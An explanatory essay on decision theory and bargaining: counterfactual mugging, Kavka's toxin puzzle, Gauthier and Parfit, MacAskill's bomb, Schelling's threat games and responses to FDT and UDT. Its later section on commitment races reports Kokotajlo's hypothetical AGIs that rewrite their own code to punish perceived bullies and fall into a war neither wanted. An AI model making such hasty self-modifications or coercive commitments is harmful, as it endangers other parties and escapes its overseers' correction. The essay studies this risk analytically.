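Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that you would be better off if Omega predicted that you would pay and a very accurate blackmailer predicted that you would refuse. They disagree about what to do once Omega has asked you for $100, or the blackmailer has written to you by mistake. On one view, an act is rational if it belongs to the policy that was best in advance, so you should pay Omega and refuse the blackmailer. On the other, it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it, so you should keep your $100 and pay the blackmailer.

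Philosophers were having this argument long before Nesov's post, mostly about promises and threats.

### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines an eccentric billionaire who shows you a vial of toxin. If you drink it, you will be painfully ill for a day, with no lasting effects. He will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which would be in your account hours before the time to drink.

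Most people would gladly be ill for a day to get the million. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or have missed it, and drinking will only make you ill. If you are rational, you won't drink, and you can see that tonight. Kavka concluded that you can't intend to do something you know you will have no reason to do, so you can't get the million.

Omega is stricter than the billionaire. Someone who sincerely intended at midnight to drink the toxin, then changed her mind over lunch, would keep the million and stay well, but Omega would count her as a refuser.

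Someone who plans to refuse on tails is a refuser, even if she hopes to count as a payer until the coin lands. If she is convinced that paying on tails is irrational, and she expects to be rational, she can't sincerely plan to pay. Her belief therefore costs her the $10,000 on heads, unless something other than her beliefs will determine what she does. This loss doesn't show that her belief is false, since people can also lose money by believing true things.

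### Gauthier's answer and Parfit's reply

David Gauthier thought you should drink the toxin. The usual theory of self-interest is that an act is rational if you can expect it to be best for you. In Gauthier's version, as Parfit (2001) describes it, you should aim to benefit yourself only through your dispositions, and an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is best for you to have. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, restates this in terms of plans. You should do an act now if it is part of a plan that maximised your expected utility at some earlier time. On this theory you should follow the best policy in every mugging. Schwarz complains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares never mention Gauthier, although FDT closely resembles his proposal.

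Derek Parfit replied that it can be rational to make yourself irrational. Chappell adapts one of Parfit's stories in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*. Tom always carries out his threats, however much doing so harms him, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and tells his neighbour Joe that he will blow them both up unless Joe shines his shoes, so Joe shines them. Joe then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, however much doing so harms him, which everyone can also see. Tom leaves him alone until one day, through some mental glitch, he threatens Joe again. Joe ignores the threat and they both die.

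Chappell thinks that Joe was right to take the pill but disastrously foolish to ignore the last threat. Joe is in the same position as a refuser who gets the blackmailer's letter by mistake, and a follower of Gauthier has to say that Joe was rational to ignore the threat, even though he died as a result.

Chappell also imagines a demon who tortures anyone who can reason above some low level. Greene excludes such cases, arguing that a flu treatment isn't ineffective just because somebody poisons everyone who takes it. This rules out the demon's case but not Joe's, which is as fair as Omega's because Tom responds only to what Joe would do.

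Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, retreated from his earlier position. MacIntosh (2022) lists the conditions that Gauthier came to accept. One is that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave your life worse than if you had never had the intention. Another is that you can rationally intend an act only if you can expect doing it to be rational.

The table applies the first condition to the cases discussed so far, assuming that the blackmailer is accurate enough to make refusing the best policy.

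| Case | Result of acting on the best policy | Likely result if you had never had that policy | Should you act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin puzzle | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | Nothing | Yes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Alive, −$1,000 | Left in the desert | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | −$100 | $0 | No |
| Refuser-only request, made to a payer by mistake | −$100 | $0 | No |
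| Payer-only threat, made to a refuser by mistake | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 | No |

Gauthier's later theory agrees with common intuition about the driver, the bomb and Omega. But if paying on tails would be irrational, you can't rationally intend to do it, so you can't be a payer and you don't get the $10,000 on heads. Judged before the toss, being rational in this sense leaves you $4,950 worse off on average, which is the sort of result Gauthier's original theory was supposed to prevent.

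If the theory is revised to count a chance of a benefit as a benefit, it still approves of everything it did before, including Joe's last decision. A payer who sees tails has already had an even chance of $10,000, which was worth far more than $100. A refuser who gets the blackmailer's letter has also had something valuable, a much lower risk of receiving it, and Joe had already had something valuable too.

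### MacAskill's bomb

Schwarz applies Parfit's point to a person who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT's defenders say that if you were the kind of person who doesn't pay, you probably wouldn't have been threatened. Schwarz answers, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

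A defender of FDT replied that the person facing the blackmailer may be a hypothetical version of you, whom the blackmailer considers when deciding whether to make the threat. On this view, a person who refuses is probably only hypothetical. Schwarz said he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. He is right if the predictor runs no conscious simulations.

In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill devised a case that makes this harder to avoid. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you choose that box. The right one is safe but costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that you would take the right one, and she errs once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your choice.

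A follower of FDT takes the left box. If she counts her death as a $10 million loss, a policy of taking the left box costs her 10⁻¹⁷ dollars on average, and a policy of taking the right box costs about $100. This is the payer-only threat without a blackmailer. MacAskill's predictor is so accurate that she would pay the $100 only if she valued her life at more than 10²⁶ dollars.

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what each option will get you, you should choose the one that gets you most. Someone who accepts this keeps her $100 in both of Omega's cases and pays the blackmailer. The principle is attractive, but it can't settle the dispute because defenders of FDT reject it. They can add that nearly everyone who would take the left box finds it empty and takes it for free.

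It is also hard to accept Guaranteed Payoffs for muggings and still take one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a friend can see into the opaque box. Whatever she sees, you would get more by taking both boxes, so Guaranteed Payoffs implies that you should take both if she tells you what is inside. You know this without asking her. Greene cites a "principle of full information", under which you should choose an option now if you can infer that you would prefer it whatever you learned. Anyone who accepts both principles therefore takes both boxes. Followers of EDT, who take one box but refuse Omega's request, have to reject the principle of full information, which is why they would pay for a blindfold when the boxes are transparent.

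### Are the two sides answering the same question?

Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should consider how the agent's dispositions affect the situations it will face. He thinks the engineer might do well to choose FDT for a purely selfish agent in a world like ours. But he denies that this determines what an agent should do once it is in a given situation.

He would rather build an agent who follows CDT but cares about other people and has some pride. If she would sooner ruin the blackmailer than give in, refusing has the best consequences by her own values, and blackmailers will leave her alone. The same method would work on Omega, because someone who felt more than $100 worth of shame at refusing would pay. However, that person no longer cares only about money, and the original question was about someone who does.

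One proposal for ending the dispute is to call FDT a theory of commitment rather than a decision theory. You resolve now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to, without claiming that it is rational to pay Omega. If the coin lands tails and Omega asks you for $100, you can admit that keeping the money would be better for you, and pay because you resolved to. The resolution is worth making, if you can make it, because predictors who examine you afterwards will treat you as a payer.

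This describes many payers' motives well, and it drops the strange claim that your choice affects a forecast already made. But it doesn't settle the central dispute, because when the demand arrives you can still ask whether having made a resolution is a reason to keep it. If it isn't, and you know this when you make the resolution, you face the same problem as in the toxin puzzle. A drug that made you pay or a contract that penalized refusal would avoid that problem, because either would work even if you thought the resolution gave you no reason to pay.

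One side calls paying a rational act, while the other calls it an irrational act that comes from a disposition worth having. They agree on all the facts, but they give different answers to someone who is holding $100 and hasn't decided whether to hand it over. For her, the dispute is about more than the word "rational", though some people conclude that only the word is at stake. That conclusion is fair when two people are discussing how to train a child or design a machine.

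Payers and refusers also disagree about whether the average payoff is evidence for paying. A refuser can object that the $4,950 average includes the $10,000 on heads, and that the argument is circular because whether she should care about heads is what they are disputing. A payer can answer that people think about decision theory in advance to guide their future choices, when both results are still possible. This is a good answer for someone who hasn't met Omega, since she has a reason to become a payer, as the refuser already agreed. It has less force for someone who first considers the problem after the coin has landed.

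### Is it fair to ask who ends up richer?

Greene compares decision theory to medical research, in which you change one thing and observe the effect. He thinks the two sides are running different experiments. In one, you change a person's act and hold fixed everything the act can't affect, including the forecast. Everyone asked for $100 then ends up $100 richer by refusing than by paying. In the other, you change the person's decision theory before Omega examines her, so the forecast changes too, and people who pay end up richer on average.

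Some philosophers dismiss the second experiment by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene rejects this because the predictor responds only to the choice it predicts. He prefers the second experiment because he thinks it would be odd if rational people did worse than less rational people with the same abilities, beliefs and luck. But refusers don't have to find this odd. They think that rationality is a standard for acts, and that predictors can leave people worse off for being disposed to perform the right ones.

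Greene starts the second experiment at the moment when a person can adopt a decision theory. If the predictor made her forecast before you were born, no theory you adopt can influence it. Comparing payers with refusers would then show only which kind of person it is lucky to be, or which kind someone should have produced.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes this limit precise by proposing a definition of performance, which writers often leave undefined when they claim that one theory outperforms another. On this definition, a theory's performance is the average utility people would have if a policy-maker got everyone to follow it, perhaps through education.

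In Newcomb's problem, whether EDT or CDT scores higher depends on how much teaching everyone the theory changes the prediction. Suppose that teaching everyone EDT instead of CDT would lower the probability that the predictor expects them to take both boxes by Δ. If the predictor is accurate enough for followers of EDT to take one box, EDT scores higher when Δ is above $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.1%. CDT scores higher if the theory has no effect on the prediction.

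Sjölander doesn't discuss muggings, but the same method works for the coin toss. If teaching people to pay raises the probability that Omega expects them to pay by Δ, it changes their average winnings by

½ × Δ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $5,000Δ − $50.

Teaching people to pay therefore makes them richer if Δ is above 1%. If Omega made its forecasts before the lessons began, Δ is zero and each pupil loses $50 on average.

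The earlier calculations used only Omega's accuracy, but a policy of paying benefits you only if Omega's prediction depends on that policy. Suppose Omega forecasts entirely from people's ages, and is usually right because most old people pay and most young people refuse. Old people who pay are richer on average than young people who refuse, but a young person who became a payer would gain nothing, because Omega would still expect her to refuse. This problem doesn't arise if the predictor works out what you would decide, as Yudkowsky and Soares suppose.

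Even with a clear definition of performance, comparing decision theories requires choosing which agents to count. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in all "fair" dilemmas, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves or would behave in the dilemma. Schwarz replies that causal decision theorists won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair, since the outcome also depends on the contents of a box, which the agent can't influence. He finds no neutral definition of fairness under which FDT always wins.

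Schwarz's own example is a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. The man has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none, so if he follows FDT, he has children. Schwarz says that followers of FDT have much worse lives in this case than followers of CDT. A defender could answer that more of them get to live. Which group does better depends on whether you count people who were never born, much as the argument from average winnings for paying Omega depends on whether the heads outcome still counts.

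### Binding yourself before the forecast

You can bind yourself in advance by precommitment or self-modification. Precommitment means making it impossible or too expensive to break your plan, for instance by signing a contract with a penalty. Self-modification means changing what you are disposed to do, as Joe did with his pill. A follower of CDT has reason to do either before the predictor examines her.

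However, she has no reason to make the change apply to every predictor. If she redesigns herself today, she will want to pay any Omega that examines her from tomorrow onwards and refuse any that relies on what she was like yesterday. The trading agent in retro blackmail was caught by a predictor of the second kind, since the researcher already had a copy of its old code.

Neither a contract nor a pill helps if you first hear of the game when Omega asks for your money, because either would then only ensure that Omega got its $100.

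The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that a rational person sticks to the plans she has actually resolved on. Greene compares such a resolution to an anchor that a person drops when she sees that a plan is best, and from which she judges her later choices. Someone who had no warning has made no resolution, so under McClennen's theory she takes two boxes in the usual version of Newcomb's problem. For the same reason, she would refuse Omega's request in Nesov's problem, unless she had made some very general resolution years before.

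To persuade the agent to pay, you have to appeal to commitments she would have made. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive decision theory" tells people to act as they would have bound themselves to act. Yudkowsky and Soares have the same aim for functional decision theory (FDT), writing that "FDT agents simply act as they would have ideally pre-committed to act". Greene regards this as an improvement, since a theory that requires real commitments does badly whenever a prediction comes as a surprise. It is an improvement if you judge theories by how well their followers do on average. But it looks worse to someone who refuses to pay, because a promise she actually made might give her some reason to pay, and it is less clear how a promise she never made could.

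### How far back should you go?

If you should do what you would have committed yourself to, it matters when you imagine making the commitment. In Nesov's problem, you knew nothing about Omega just before the toss, which seems the natural time to choose, and by the time you did, you also knew that the coin had landed tails. So you were never in a position where you knew about the game but not how the coin had landed, and perhaps nobody was. Paying is worth $4,950 only from that position.

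You could judge policies only from standpoints you have actually occupied, but some of those were poor. Few people would want to be bound by the plans they would have made at age six, given what they believed then. If you use what you have since learned to correct the child's mistakes, you need a reason not to correct her ignorance of how the coin landed as well.

Meacham uses the probabilities you would have before getting any evidence. Greene finds that this makes the best strategy depend on how likely you think it is that the prediction is still in the future. Suppose a Newcomb predictor made her forecast at noon on 1 July 2017. Without evidence, you don't know whether that moment has passed, and under CDT, committing to take one box helps only if it hasn't. If you think the probability that it hasn't is below 0.1%, the best strategy is to take both boxes, even with a nearly perfect predictor.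 In the coin-toss case, the threshold is 1%. It is hard to see how anyone could work out such a probability without evidence.

Greene suggests that FDT may avoid this problem, because its followers ask what would happen if their decision procedure gave a certain output whenever anyone ran or predicted it. But the same problem arises with mathematical truths.

Suppose that Omega uses the 10,000th digit of pi instead of a coin. Before computing the digit, Omega commits to asking you for $100 if it is even, and to giving you $10,000 if it is odd and you would have paid had it been even. It then computes the digit and asks you for $100. If you had no idea what the digit was beforehand, you would have given even and odd a probability of one half each, and paying would again have been worth $4,950.

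Unlike a coin, which you can say might have landed heads, the digit could never have been odd. You are paying for the sake of an outcome that seemed possible only because you hadn't done the calculation. An ideal reasoner who knew all of mathematics from the start would never have expected to gain anything by being a payer.

The answer depends on how much ignorance you restore. Paying is the better policy if your earlier self gave an odd digit a probability above 1/101, or about 1%. Someone who half remembered the digit and was 99.5% sure it was even would have valued paying at 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50.

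A person who hears about the game in advance does better to commit herself to paying before she works out the digit. Suppose she works it out first. If it is odd, she can promise to pay in the even case and lose nothing, and if it is even, she can resolve to refuse. Omega forecasts what she would do if the digit were even, and in that case she would have found that it was even and resolved to refuse. Omega therefore gives her nothing when it is odd.

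That argument explains why ignorance can be useful, but not whose ignorance should count. Suppose Omega uses the second decimal digit of pi, which is 4. A child who has never heard of pi might think it equally likely to be odd or even. Hardly anyone would say that an adult who has known "3.14" since school should hand over $100 because she didn't know it as a child.

A defender of paying could say that you should set aside only what you learned after Omega made its forecast, since a commitment made after that would have been useless. This gives sensible answers in both examples, but it means that two people with the same knowledge and aims can be right to respond differently to the same request. Someone who worked out the 10,000th digit last week, before Omega examined her, should refuse, while someone who worked it out this morning, after Omega examined her, should pay.

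## What changes if the threatener also chooses a policy?

So far, only the person facing the demand has chosen a policy. Omega and the blackmailer followed fixed rules, and the best policy was the one that did best against the given rule. But a blackmailer wants money, so he might follow a different rule if it brought him more.

Suppose a threatener can demand $100 from a victim and threaten her with a loss of $1,000. Making the threat costs him $10, and carrying it out costs another $50. Once he has made the threat, he can't back out. The table shows what each of them gains or loses.

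| | Her policy is to pay | Her policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| He threatens | He gains $90, she loses $100 | He loses $60, she loses $1,000 |
| He doesn't threaten | $0 for both | $0 for both |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither person could do better by changing only their own. "Threaten, pay" is one, because he would give up $90 by not threatening and she would lose $900 more by refusing. "Don't threaten, refuse" is another, because he would lose $60 by threatening and she would gain nothing by switching to "pay" when nobody is asking her for money.

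She can deter him without refusing every time. If she pays with probability p, a threat earns him an average of $150p − $60, so he does better to leave her alone if p is below 0.4.

She is $100 better off in the second equilibrium, and he is $90 better off in the first. We can't tell from the definition of an equilibrium which one to expect.

### Who can back out?

Game theorists often choose between equilibria by backward induction. They start with the last decision in the game, work out the best choice for the person making it, and then move back to the previous decision, taking the later one as settled.

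If the threatener can't back out, the victim decides last. Paying costs her $100 and refusing costs her $1,000, so she pays. He foresees this and threatens her.

If he can back out, he decides whether to carry out the threat after she refuses. Carrying it out would cost him $50 and gain him nothing, so he would drop it. She foresees this and would refuse to pay. He foresees her refusal, so he makes no threat and saves his $10. The payoffs are the same as before, but backward induction now selects the equilibrium without a threat.

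Backward induction rules out any plan that a player would want to abandon when the time came to carry it out. Without the binding commitment, this rules out the threatener's plan to spend $50 on pointless harm, and with the commitment, it rules out the victim's plan to lose $1,000 when she could lose $100. Followers of FDT and UDT reject this method because they think it can be rational to carry out such a plan. But if they let the victim stick to a costly plan, they have to let the threatener do so too.

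Being able to bind himself is worth up to $90 to the threatener. The economist Thomas Schelling, who made this kind of advantage famous, wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Once the seller knows about the bet, she can only accept $16,000 or turn him down.

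The threatener could make a similar bet, promising to forfeit more than $50 if she refuses and he does nothing. But Schelling noticed that the other side can undo such a contract by buying a release from the third party. Once she has refused, they would both like to cancel the threat, since it has already failed. If she expects that they will, she has less reason to pay.

Reputation could also give him a reason to carry out the threat. If dropping one threat would lead the next victim to refuse, spending $50 to carry it out now protects a gain of $90 later. A victim can also build a reputation for refusing, but it costs her more. Refusing a threat that he then carries out costs her $900 more than paying, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents more than nine later demands. Neither has this motive if the threatener, like Omega, deals with each person once and nobody else finds out.

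Slantchev, in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014), and Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), both argue that a threat can be believable even if it would hurt the person making it at least as much as the victim. Schelling quotes an old history of India on bards who guarded treasure by threatening to wound and finally kill themselves if anyone robbed them. Robbers generally left them alone because they feared being responsible for the bards' deaths.

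In the $100 game, a victim who believed the threatener was bound to carry out his threat would still pay even if carrying it out cost him $5,000 instead of $50. The cost matters when he isn't sure that she will pay. If it is $50, the threat is worth making when the chance of a refusal is below 60%, but if it is $5,000, that chance has to be below about 1.8%.

### Whose policy responds to whose?

Schelling defines a threat as a commitment to react in a certain way to what someone else does, unlike an ordinary commitment, which fixes what you will do. The threatener leaves the victim with what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to prevent the harm, and makes sure she knows it.

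The target's best defence is to commit first. If she has visibly bound herself to refuse before the threatener makes his threat, he can't change her behaviour and can only cause a loss for both of them. Schelling adds that stubbornness or disbelief will also protect her, but only if the threatener learns of it before he binds himself. Being out of town when the threat arrives doesn't help her if he can no longer withdraw it.

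| Order of commitment | Threatener | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| She binds herself to refuse, and he responds to that | $0 | $0 |
| He binds himself to the threat, and she responds to that | +$90 | −$100 |
| Both bind themselves before learning what the other has done | −$60 | −$1,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares' blackmailer belongs in the first row, since she forecasts the victim's policy and chooses the best response to it. A story on LessWrong reverses this arrangement. A baron wants 10 units of value from a countess to keep their affair quiet. If he reveals it, each of them will lose 100 units. He considers four tactics: revealing the affair only if she doesn't pay, only if she does, whatever she does, or never. He assumes that she will know his tactic and respond in the way that is best for her. She would pay only under the first, so he chooses that one.

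The baron wins because the countess treats his tactic as fixed, while he treats her choice as determined by his tactic. If both tried to take the baron's position, each would be wrong about the other. The story's author puts Omega in the baron's position in Newcomb's problem. Omega has a rule that depends on what you do, but you have no rule that depends on which rule Omega follows.

Several readers asked why the countess couldn't decide never to pay. Another reader corrected the author, saying the story shows that a countess designed in a particular way is open to blackmail, not that every countess is. Her brother could also help her by threatening to shoot the baron if he blackmails her, provided the baron treats the threat as fixed.

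Schelling describes two people who bargain by letter, so neither can see what the other has done. In their culture, the words "cross my heart" make an offer absolutely binding as soon as it is signed. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, which leaves them stuck with incompatible offers.

In the $100 game, the victim and the threatener should accept different risks of such a clash. Suppose he will threaten her unless he learns in time that she has bound herself to refuse. Because a clash costs her ten times as much as paying, she should bind herself only if the chance that he will learn is above 90%. He should threaten her if the chance that she has already bound herself is below 60%.

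So the victim and the threatener can clash without either having reasoned badly. She may know that 95% of threateners find out about such commitments, and he may know that only 30% of victims make them. They clash when a threatener among the 5% who don't find out meets a victim among the 30% who have committed.

### Can a threatener gain by ignoring the victim's policy?

In an exchange of letters, a person who can't receive any may have the best position. Schelling points out that the other side's commitment can't deter someone who never learns of it, and if the other side knows this, they have to give way. He also observes that people keep well away from taxis because taxi drivers are known not to mind dents and scratches.

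A predictor could gain something similar by not predicting. Followers of FDT and UDT refuse to pay a blackmailer who predicts them accurately, but they pay one who they know would have threatened them whatever their policy was. A threatener who visibly ignores their policies therefore gets $90 from each of them instead of nothing.

One LessWrong reader proposed committing himself to decide whether to blackmail people without regard to how they would respond. Another replied that the plan was defective because he would be threatening people on whom threats don't work. With the amounts in the $100 game, the plan makes money only if more than 40% of the people he threatens pay.

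The victim could add an exception to her policy. Under one proposal, the countess would pay only blackmailers who would have threatened her in any case, and only if nobody had made them that way on purpose. She would need to know the blackmailer's history, like the driver who swerves only for genuine boulders. According to a reply to *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence), hiding this history wouldn't work for long. If many people secretly turned themselves into the equivalent of rocks with ultimatums written on them, others would eventually suspect and refuse every rock.

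This answer is right about incentives, but acting on it may be expensive. Each time the victim refuses a rock, she loses $900 more than if she had paid. Refusing all rocks is the better policy only if paying would bring her more than ten times as many of them. She can't count on that when most rocks were always rocks and didn't become so because they expected her to pay.

The 2025 post describes a further gap. Someone could resolve to give in to a rock only if it became one before its maker could have known about this resolution. Giving in to such rocks doesn't harm the incentives one creates for others, because the rocks' makers weren't responding to those incentives. But it lets people who bind themselves early and thoughtlessly get what they want.

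A refuser also has to decide what counts as a threat, because she doesn't want to turn down ordinary trades. Trades, too, leave her with two options, one of which suits the other party better. The usual distinction is that a threat makes both options worse for her than if the threatener had left her alone. Another discussion on LessWrong is about why that comparison should matter once he has made his demand, since being left alone is no longer possible.

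One reader suggested distinguishing threats from offers by asking what the person demanding money would have done if he had thought his target couldn't respond to incentives. An ordinary blackmailer would have left her alone. A sadist who values harming her at more than the $50 it costs him would have harmed her anyway, so by this test his demand for $100 is an offer to sell her something. The reader noticed that the test rewards people for becoming sadists. He thought he could respond by asking whether they would have become sadists if they hadn't expected him to pay, but that works only if he can find out.

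### The race to commit first

If the first agent to commit wins, every agent has a reason to commit quickly. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats themselves. The first of them to commit can largely control what the others do.

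His simplest example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it in time. If both throw out their steering wheels at once, they crash.

An agent can commit "first" without committing earlier in time. In Kokotajlo's account, each agent learns about the others in its own order while making its own choices, and it gives way to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent that can predict others by thinking about them, as Omega can, may discover a commitment it would have been better off not knowing about. It therefore has a reason to commit itself before it has thought very much.

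Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI). He imagines two AGIs that each briefly consider the danger of bullies and then alter themselves to punish any bully severely. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for a fair division, but they sometimes give different results. When the AGIs meet many years later, each finds that the other meets its definition of a bully, and they are locked into a war that neither wanted.

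An obvious objection is that agents this intelligent would see the danger and make better commitments. Kokotajlo answers that they would all benefit from thinking longer, but each has a reason to commit before the others do, so they may commit before they are wise enough to do it well. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that people find it hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, but she couldn't bind herself to do it. A program may only have to change its code. He adds that people do fight where nobody keeps order.

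He isn't certain that the problem is serious. But his argument shows that the victim's early commitment to refuse, which looked sensible against a fixed predictor, is the same move a bully would make.

### Does choosing by policy settle the contest?

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto 2024) argues that followers of FDT and UDT can still get into commitment races, even though they don't need to bind themselves and don't give in just because a threat has arrived. If a UDT follower's prior is that most opponents back down, her best policy may be to act aggressively whatever she later learns. If her opponent has a similar prior, he does the same, so neither backs down and both end up worse off.

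The victim and threatener with the crossed commitments are an example of this. She refuses because she thinks 95% of threateners will learn her policy, and he threatens because he thinks 70% of victims will pay. Each follows the policy that is best by their own prior, and together they lose $1,060. UDT specifies how to choose given a prior, but it doesn't require the two players' priors to be compatible.

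Soto describes the underlying difficulty as a trade-off. If you let your choice depend on what the other person does, you can avoid a crash, but you also give them a way to control you. Ignoring what they do removes that control, along with your ability to avoid a crash. Learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore doesn't solve the problem, because that decision depends on everything you have learned, and the other person can exploit that too.

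Yudkowsky objected that being updateless doesn't mean being afraid of information. Someone who follows an updateless theory learns whatever she can and responds as her earlier self would have wanted, so learning something can't hurt her. Soto agreed with this description but thought the problem remained, because her earlier self still had to decide which facts should affect her choices, and may have decided badly because she knew very little about other agents then.

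Another reader doubted that such agents could race at all, because each runs a fixed procedure and its reasoning only reveals a decision that was already determined. Soto answered that the agent doesn't know the result while it is still reasoning. It may stop early if it thinks that doing so and being aggressive makes the other agent more likely to yield.

A third suggestion was to set aside what you observe but always take account of what you calculate. Someone who did this would pay Omega after a coin toss but not after working out a digit of pi, and would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto worried that other agents might not accept the same limit, and could gain at the expense of someone who did.

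The most practical proposal is for the victim to refuse at random, just often enough to make threats unprofitable. In the $100 game, if she refuses 61% of the time, a threatener loses $1.50 on average by threatening her, so one who knows her policy will leave her alone. If he threatens her by mistake, she loses $649 on average, compared with $1,000 if she always refused. Random refusal is therefore better than always paying if mistaken threats occur less than about 15% of the time, while the limit for always refusing is 10%. But the policy doesn't deter a threatener who doesn't know it, and against him she would have done better to pay.

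### Making a clash less costly

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* accepts that both sides may commit without looking, and tries to limit the damage. Each side has to commit before it looks at what the other has done, and before it has put so much computing power into the decision that others can no longer work out what it chose. The paper argues that neither deadline is urgent, so each side can take its time choosing a commitment that is likely to fit with the other's.

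In the post's example, two agents each commit to a share of a pie before seeing the other's claim. If both claim 49%, there is no conflict. If both claim 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with 47%. Under the same rule, two agents who claimed 60% would each end up with 20%, so they lose far more from a greedy claim than from a small misjudgement.

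The author gave this solution a 75% chance of working, then three days later reported a potentially fatal flaw, the gap about thoughtless rocks. He still thought the rule might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster. The rule doesn't help much with the $100 threat as it stands, because the victim loses either nothing more or the whole $1,000. Schelling recommends dividing a large threat into a series of small ones, mainly because small threats are easier to believe. Dividing the threat would also let both sides discover a clash before either had lost much.

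Another proposal is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding. At the end of the delay, each side can confirm or withdraw its commitment, depending on what the others have done. This would catch accidental clashes, but the sides might still wait for each other to withdraw, and its author admits that the delay could start new races.

In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published a research agenda on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to the way people bargain that leave everyone better off. In the $100 game, the threatener and his target might agree that if she doesn't pay, he will tear up a piece of paper instead of doing the harm, and that both will otherwise act as if the paper were worth $1,000 to her. The agreement doesn't change whether she pays. But if he threatens her and she refuses, she keeps her $1,000 and he saves the $50 he would have spent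 on the harm.

The threatener will agree to this only if he believes that she would pay $100 to save a piece of paper, and she would obviously be tempted not to. They also have to agree before either makes a commitment that rules it out. CLR calls the danger that such a commitment comes first "lock-out" and plans to study what might cause it.

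## Does it matter that you feel mugged?

So far, the muggings have been about money alone, but someone who gives Omega $100 and gets nothing back may also feel robbed. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* could see no reason to pay and reported a gut reaction of "Hell no!" Such a feeling might matter because it is unpleasant, because it makes people refuse, or because it signals a threat.

### The feeling as a cost

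Suppose that paying Omega feels as bad as losing a further sum D, on top of the $100. That belongs in the payoffs like any other loss. In the coin-toss case with a perfect predictor, the policy of paying is then worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × ($100 + D) = $4,950 − D/2.

If Omega always predicts correctly, refusing is worth nothing, so paying is the better policy unless feeling mugged is as bad as losing another $9,900. If Omega is right 99% of the time, the limit is $9,700. Hardly anyone feels that bad about being mugged for $100.

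Under the refuser-only request, Omega asks payers for money only by mistake. At 99% accuracy, a payer feels mugged once in 100 times, and the feeling would have to be as bad as losing $97,900 to make refusing the better policy. Under the payer-only threat, the feeling counts in favour of refusing. A blackmailer's 99% accuracy is too low to make refusing worthwhile on money alone, but it would be high enough if giving in felt as bad as losing another $9,100 or so.

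It matters whether the unpleasant part is paying or being asked. If being asked is just as unpleasant for people who refuse, the feeling gives no reason to prefer either policy in the coin-toss case, where payers and refusers are asked equally often. If the predictor asks only people it expects to refuse, the feeling becomes a reason to be a payer, because payers are seldom asked.

People who refuse to pay can end up feeling bad too. When one reader had a gut reaction against paying, someone asked them to imagine the coin landing heads and Omega saying, "I'm sorry, I would have given you $10000", except that it had predicted they would refuse to pay $100. Anyone who heard this would wish they had been a payer. The reader replied that the coin had already landed tails. But before the toss, regret on heads is as likely as resentment on tails, so anyone who counts one should count the other.

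### The feeling as part of your disposition

Resentment can also determine whether you pay. If you would lose your temper and refuse when Omega asked for the $100, you are someone who refuses, whatever you think of the arguments.

The economists Jack Hirshleifer, in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank, in *Passions within Reason* (1988), argue that emotions like this can be useful as commitment devices because they overrule calculation. In one of Frank's examples, a thief considers stealing a $200 briefcase. The owner could get it back by going to court, but would lose $300 in earnings. If the thief expects the owner to care only about money, he can steal the briefcase safely. If he expects the owner to be angry enough to go to court anyway, he leaves it alone, and the owner keeps both the briefcase and his earnings.

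This works only if the thief can see the temper. Frank thinks people can often read each other's emotions because emotions are hard to fake. Omega and the blackmailer forecast what you would do, so they don't need to study your face. But your anger has to last, because the blackmailer gives you 24 hours, and if you would be furious in the morning but pay in the evening, she will predict that you'll pay.

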